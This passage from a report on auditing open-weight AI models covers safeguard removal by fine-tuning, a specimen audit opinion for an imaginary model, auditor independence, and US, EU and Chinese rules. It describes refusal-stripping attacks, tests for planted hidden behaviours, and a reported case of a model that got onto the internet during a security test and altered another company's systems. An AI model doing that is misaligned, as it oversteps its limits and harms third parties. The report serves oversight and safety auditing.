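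No platform can inspect a copy on somebody's own computer or on another site. 10a Labs left private collections, direct downloads and the Chinese sites ModelScope and Gitee out of its count. Businesses also distribute modified models. Gizmodo reported that a Palo Alto startup launched a version of GLM-5.3 in 2026 with many of the usual safeguards removed. CTC Sentinel recommends placing obligations on companies that run models for others. Those obligations would apply to some of these services but not to private copies.

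Stricter removal could also drive people towards hosts that keep no public records. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues more generally that restricting access to open models may undermine the safety it is meant to protect. This risk is a reason to remove only models built for crime and leave others visible and labelled, so that researchers can at least count and test them.

### Using the findings in the next audit

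A developer cannot recall a released model, but it can compare the audit's predictions with what people did to the model afterwards. If an auditor estimated that a skilled person would need a week to remove the refusals, and a working copy without them appeared on the afternoon of the release, the estimate was too long. The maker of one removal tool says he removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. An auditor of Google's next open-weight model should start from that figure and expect strong evidence for any claim that its refusals will last longer.

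The auditor can make the same comparison for capability by running the original tests on the most capable modified copies available six months after release. If the auditor's own best attempt scored 49% and a public copy scores 58%, the audit underestimated the worst case by at least nine points, and the next audit needs better methods or a wider safety margin. If the public copies score lower than the auditor's attempt, the result is less informative, because the most capable copies may be private.

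Monitoring also shows which versions people run. In 10a Labs' sample, 43% of the applications mentioned Ollama, a service that supplies models ready to run on ordinary computers, and 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. Many of these applications probably run compressed copies, so the auditor should include the most popular compressed formats in the next round of tests.

Some flaws will be discovered only through a modified copy. The developer can publish a warning, but *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) found a gap between security warnings about models and what application developers do. The auditor can still check whether the flaw came from the released version. If it did, the developer's next model may have the same flaw, especially if it uses the same base model or training data. The auditor can test for the flaw before the new model's weights are released.

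## Writing the audit opinion and meeting legal requirements

Many people who rely on an audit will read only its opinion, the page or two in which the auditor states a conclusion and signs it. If the limits of that conclusion appear only in an annex, a company that quotes the audit will probably leave them out. The auditor should therefore put them in the opinion itself.

Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to state their scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. They also want auditors to explain any exclusions, such as a risk they skipped because the developer refused access. An opinion on an open-weight model also has to identify the exact files audited, state the budget for each attack, and name the events after which readers should stop relying on the opinion.

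### A specimen opinion

Heron-7B is an imaginary model with 7 billion parameters. Most of the figures in this specimen come from the earlier worked examples.

> **Independent opinion on Heron-7B, December 1, 2026. Limited assurance (AAL-1).**
>
> 1. *Files.* This opinion covers the release folder with the hashes in Annex A, run at full precision with the developer's recommended settings.
> 2. *Access.* For ten weeks before release, the auditor had the weights, a copy of the model without its safeguards, and the developer's own test results. The developer did not provide the training data.
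> 3. *The developer claims that the model answers fewer than 2% of harmful requests.* The auditor sent 300 requests in English (30 templates with ten variants each), and the model answered none. Allowing for the similarity between variants, the auditor is 95% confident that the rate is below 2% for this pool of requests. The result supports the claim for this pool only.
> 4. *The developer claims that fine-tuning on a stated budget cannot raise the model's score on a hazardous biology test to 50%, the danger level that the developer set in advance.* The budget was $50,000 for training data, $136 of computing per run, and three weeks' work by two specialists. The best score rose from 28% to 49%, with a margin of error of five points. The copy without safeguards scored 70%. The auditor cannot confirm the claim.
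> 5. *The developer claims that the release adds no more than five points to existing hacking capability.* With refusals removed, Heron-7B solved 60% of 70 tasks. The best existing model that runs on the same hardware solved 50%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about zero to 20 points. The auditor cannot confirm the claim.
> 6. *The developer claims that the weights contain none of the hidden behaviours in Annex B.* The auditor found none. On test copies, the same methods found 18 of 25 planted behaviours and wrongly flagged one of 20 clean copies. The result makes such behaviour less likely but does not rule it out.
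> 7. *Exclusions.* The auditor did not examine other languages, compressed copies, the companion filter, chemical weapons, or any company's hosted service.
> 8. *Validity.* Paragraphs 3 and 6 apply only to the files in Annex A. Paragraphs 4 and 5 expire on June 1, 2027, or earlier if someone publishes a more effective attack, a modified copy that scores above 49%, or a stronger model for the same hardware.

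The auditor could not confirm two of the four claims, but that does not make them false. In paragraph 4, the best score was one point below the danger level of 50%, so the true figure for that attack could be above or below it. A best score of 56% would have disproved the claim, because even the low end of the margin of error would have been above 50%. A score of 40% would have supported the claim, but only for the attacks the auditor tried. The developer can respond by strengthening the safeguard, making a narrower claim or delaying the release.

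### The same audit in three words

If the developer summarizes this opinion on its website as "safeguards independently audited", the phrase is literally true, but readers may draw several conclusions from it that the audit does not support.

| Unsupported inference | What the opinion supports |
|---|---|
| The model passed | The auditor could not confirm two of four claims |
| The model refuses all harmful requests | It refused 300 English requests from one pool |
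| The safeguards are hard to remove | Fine-tuning restored half of the suppressed performance, for $136 of computing once the data existed |
| Every copy of the model has these safeguards | The refusal result covers only the files in Annex A |
| The auditor tested all the safeguards | The auditor did not test the companion filter |
| The auditor saw everything relevant | The developer withheld the training data |
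| The conclusions are still current | Two of them expire by June 2027 |
| The auditor had nothing to gain from a good result | Neither the phrase nor the specimen shows who chose and paid the auditor |

The last row exposes a gap in the specimen too. A complete opinion would name the auditor's client and disclose any other financial ties.

The developer could write a fair summary that is not much longer: "An independent auditor tested the original files of Heron-7B. The model refused 300 harmful requests in English, but the auditor could not confirm that its safeguards withstand fine-tuning. Modified copies may have no safeguards." Brundage and colleagues suggest that a company publish a summary with the auditor's statement that it is fair. An auditor should not sign such a statement for the three-word version.

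### When an opinion stops being valid

The count in paragraph 3 will stay true as long as the files exist, but the conclusions in paragraphs 4 and 5 depend on what other people can do, so they can become outdated even if nobody changes the files.

Brundage and colleagues propose two ways to keep readers from relying on an outdated conclusion: a fixed expiry date and "live certification". Under live certification, someone keeps a current record of the audit's assumptions and flags or downgrades the certificate when one of them fails. The certificate would specify conditions such as the model version, the safety settings and how the developer offers the model, and would define which changes are large enough to require a new review. Slow-changing matters such as governance might need a thorough check once or twice a year, a new release would trigger its own review, and software would monitor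 a hosted service continuously.

The retesting rule of Tse and colleagues, which they call "delta evaluation triggers", calls for new tests when either the model or its mode of release changes. If an auditor tested a model as a hosted service, publishing its weights is therefore a material change, even if every file stays the same. The auditor may have counted filters and account bans as safeguards, and these no longer restrict anyone once the weights are public.

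Both schemes work best when the developer knows about the change and reports it. Many of the events that could undermine an opinion on an open-weight model happen outside the developer's organization, so the auditor needs to look for them. The table applies this to Heron-7B.

| Event | Who is likely to notice | Effect on the opinion |
|---|---|---|
| The developer publishes a new version | The developer | The opinion does not cover it, and the auditor retests the affected parts |
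| A stranger fine-tunes a private copy | Probably nobody | Paragraphs 3 and 6 do not apply to that copy |
| A researcher publishes a cheaper attack | An auditor who follows the research | The auditor repeats the tests in paragraph 4 |
| A public copy scores 58% on the biology test | An auditor who tests popular copies | If its maker stayed within the budget, the claim in paragraph 4 is false |
| Much better agent software appears | An auditor or any user | The auditor repeats the tests in paragraphs 4 and 5 |
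| Another developer releases a stronger model | Almost everyone | The auditor recalculates the difference in paragraph 5 |

It is harder to decide how much a model's capability must change before an auditor should certify it again. Accountants have established ways to judge whether an error in a company's books is material, but Brundage and colleagues note that there is no agreement yet on this threshold for AI models. Until there is, the auditor can at least set a number in advance, such as a change of five points on a named test, so that nobody can argue about the threshold after seeing the result.

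Tse and colleagues also warn that estimates of the remaining risk are more uncertain for an open-weight model than for one behind a controlled API, and they want developers to account for this when reporting and using the estimates. The five-point margin in the specimen covers only measurement error. No standard formula gives a margin for the chance that somebody will find a better attack, so the auditor should state plainly that the five points do not include it.

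People can keep using a model after an auditor withdraws its opinion. Brundage and colleagues imagine a public tracker, run by an oversight body, that shows each company's lead auditor and recent audit conclusions. For open-weight models, the tracker could list opinions by file hash, so that deployers could check whether the opinion on their copy still stands. Someone would have to pay for the monitoring this requires, and the simplest way is to include at least a year of follow-up in the original audit contract.

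### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The developer usually chooses the auditor, pays it and decides whether to hire it again. A fee that does not depend on the result removes only the most obvious conflict of interest. An auditor may still expect to lose future work or access to the next model if its opinion is harsh. Brundage and colleagues point out that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries, and call for progress towards other payment models by the end of 2026.

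Until then, they recommend several safeguards from financial auditing:

- Lead auditors should own no shares in the company they audit, and everyone else on the team should disclose any that they hold.
- People who move between an auditor and a developer should wait for a set period before working on an audit of their former employer.
- Auditing firms should keep audits strictly separate from consulting.
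- No single client should supply a large share of a firm's income.

The last rule will be difficult to follow. Other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence when it supplies more than 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. A firm with six equal clients gets about 17% from each, and there are few frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit may have to be higher for AI, or that firms could take on clients outside frontier AI.

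Auditors may also fear lawsuits. If an honest opinion causes a company's share price to fall, the company might sue the auditor, a much smaller firm. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors will therefore turn down the riskiest models, for which outside checks are most valuable. They propose narrow legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, but warn against rules that would leave neither the developer nor the auditor liable for harm.

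Open weights solve part of the independence problem, because after release anyone with the hardware can repeat the tests without the developer's money or permission. Independent researchers overturned much of the published evidence for TAR and RepNoise this way. An auditor who knows that outsiders can check the figures has a strong reason to report them honestly. But outsiders cannot repeat the tests before release, and they can never repeat checks of training data or internal records. A sensible arrangement would be a paid audit before release, with enough of the method published afterwards for others to repeat the tests.

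#### Control over publication

An independent auditor still needs the right to publish. METR, for example, needed OpenAI's approval to publish its review of the gpt-oss study. If a developer withheld approval for an unwelcome finding, readers would have no way to tell.

Brundage and colleagues would let a company correct factual errors in a draft report and put its response to the conclusions on record. They want an arbitrator to settle disputes over what to leave out of the report. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they think the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion. They also favour standard contract terms, which would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor.

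Some redactions are justified. A detailed account of how the auditor raised Heron-7B's biology score would help others do the same. The auditor can publish the cost and result of each attack and give the method only to people who need it, such as the developer and government specialists. A developer should not be able to cite this risk to withhold the score.

### What the law requires

Three American states have passed similar laws on the largest AI models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) came first, in 2025, followed by the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and then the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The table compares these laws with the European Union's AI Act.

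| Law | Applies from | Covers open-weight releases? | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Yes, above the size thresholds | The developer assesses its own models and discloses how far it involved outside evaluators |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Yes, above the size thresholds | The same |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, with audits from January 2028 | Yes, above the size thresholds | An independent auditor checks the developer's compliance every year |
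| EU AI Act | August 2025 for general-purpose models | Yes | The provider evaluates the model for systemic risks |

The starting dates for the state laws appear in DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Morrison Foerster also confirms that only the Illinois law requires annual independent audits.

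#### Which open-weight developers the state laws cover

All three laws define "deploy" to include making a model available to others for modification or copying. Publishing weights clearly fits that description, and none of the definitions exempts open-weight models.

The size thresholds exclude far more developers. A "frontier model" is one whose training took more than 10^26 operations, and the heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours to train. If each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, training took about 3 × 10^24 operations, or 3% of the threshold. The laws almost certainly cover OpenAI because of its larger models, but they probably do not treat gpt-oss-120b as a frontier model. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind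 the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation.

The laws also don't cover most people who modify models. California and New York define a frontier developer by the computing power that the person has used or intends to use, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. Someone who removes the refusals from a large model on a rented server uses a tiny fraction of that.

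The laws' definition of catastrophic risk is stricter in one respect than many developers' own comparisons. It excludes information that people can already get in much the same form, but only if they can get it from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore cite a textbook, but not a rival's chatbot, to show that information is already available. For this kind of information, the laws use a baseline close to the pre-AI one, which does not rise when another company releases a model.

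#### What the Illinois audit checks

From 2028, a large frontier developer in Illinois must hire a third party each year for an "independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". The section requires the developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, to report on each new model, and to avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The audit therefore concerns the developer's conduct, and the auditor does not have to test whether the model is dangerous or whether its safeguards work.

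The audit's value depends heavily on the developer's framework. Developers choose their own danger thresholds, so one with a weak framework could follow it perfectly and receive a good report. But a developer that promises in its framework to test maliciously fine-tuned copies before every open release would have to show the auditor that it did so. Customers and officials who want better audits of open-weight models could start by asking developers to make that promise.

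Another weakness is that the audit is annual, while the developer must publish its report on a model no later than release day. An auditor might discover in December that the developer skipped a required test before publishing the weights in February.

The law has fairly detailed rules on independence. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The report must describe any material failures to comply, the auditor's methods and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and the audit provisions don't limit how much of an auditor's income may come from one client.

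The developer must also give the auditor all reasonably necessary material, including unredacted documents, though it may restrict copying and note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, it must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and security details but must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can. Requiring both documents is much better than letting a developer publish only its own summary, since readers can compare the summary with the redacted report.

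#### Misleading claims about an audit

All three states forbid frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statements are made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. In New York, a large developer that breaks this rule or fails to follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

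The slogan "safeguards independently audited" could fall under these rules if a covered developer used it to suggest that a model cannot help with biological weapons, though much would depend on the context. In Illinois, the annual auditor also has reason to look at such statements, because the audit covers the requirements of the section that contains the ban.

#### The European Union

The EU requirement is closer to a test of the model itself. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) explains that providers of the most advanced general-purpose models must evaluate them for systemic risks, meaning risks with large-scale effects on society. A Code of Practice from July 2025 specifies that evaluations should address specific ways harm could occur, meet high scientific standards and match the model's expected use.

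EU law also requires regulators to keep demands proportionate. Mougan and colleagues, several of whom work at the European AI Office, suggest starting with tests that need few resources and moving to more intensive ones only if the first results are worrying or unclear. A model that clearly fails an easy hacking exercise is unlikely to succeed at a real attack. For an open-weight model, testers can safely rely on this reasoning only if they have first removed the model's refusals. Mougan and colleagues list open-source availability among the early signs of risk that could guide the choice of tests, so an open release may justify more demanding tests.

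The code is voluntary and covers both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues report that it encourages providers of open-weight models to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to later users.

Someone who modifies a model can also become a provider. According to Tse and colleagues' summary of the EU rules, this happens when the changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A company that fine-tunes a model to sort insurance claims would probably not become a provider. Someone who removes the refusals from a highly capable model might, because this inexpensive change can greatly increase the risk. However, regulators may struggle to find a person who uploads the modified model anonymously. An auditor who examines a deployer should ask whether the company has considered if its changes make it a provider, and whether it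 has kept a record of them.

### The American voluntary review

The US federal government has a separate scheme for testing models before release, but it apparently excludes open-weight ones. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order that lets the government access certain models during the 30 days before release. On August 4, the White House showed leading AI companies a framework for testing them. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which relayed accounts given to American media, developers would voluntarily submit only closed American models with "state-of-the-art" hacking abilities. Initially exempt open-weight models might still face review after a jump in capability.

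*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) and *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) also reported the exemption. Hess added that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* later reported that the framework was still unpublished, so outsiders cannot check the exact terms of the exemption or whether it still applies.

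MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes the exemption partly to a campaign led by the chipmaker Nvidia and an association of small technology companies. MacCarthy gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason why publishing them should exempt the model from the same testing.

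The common objection that reviewing open-weight models is pointless, because anyone can remove their safeguards, applies only to tests of refusals. It does not apply to tests of worst-case capability, which are most useful before release, so on this reasoning open-weight models need an early review more than closed ones do. MacCarthy answers the objection differently, arguing that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, for example by fine-tuning them. This is true but a weaker answer, because the provider of a closed model can still block the customers involved.

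MacCarthy also wants to ban models that fail, and argues that a ban could be enforced against hosting sites and cloud companies even if some copies survived elsewhere. This would probably deter ordinary users, but it would do less to stop well-equipped attackers with their own hardware. MacCarthy concedes that companies and customers outside US jurisdiction would be hard to reach without international cooperation.

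### China's governance framework

China's rules for generative AI services, in force since 2023, apply to both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues found that the rules deal mostly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and less with the particular dangers of advanced models.

The country's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, addresses open models more directly in its AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 of September 2026. As Tse and colleagues describe it, the committee recommends that developers and open-source communities agree on shared rules, tell users about the risks and security duties that come with a downloaded model, and specify prohibited uses. An auditor could check whether a developer has followed these recommendations. But the warnings will reach later users only if everyone who passes on a modified copy repeats them, and uploaders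 on Hugging Face often fail to repeat use restrictions.
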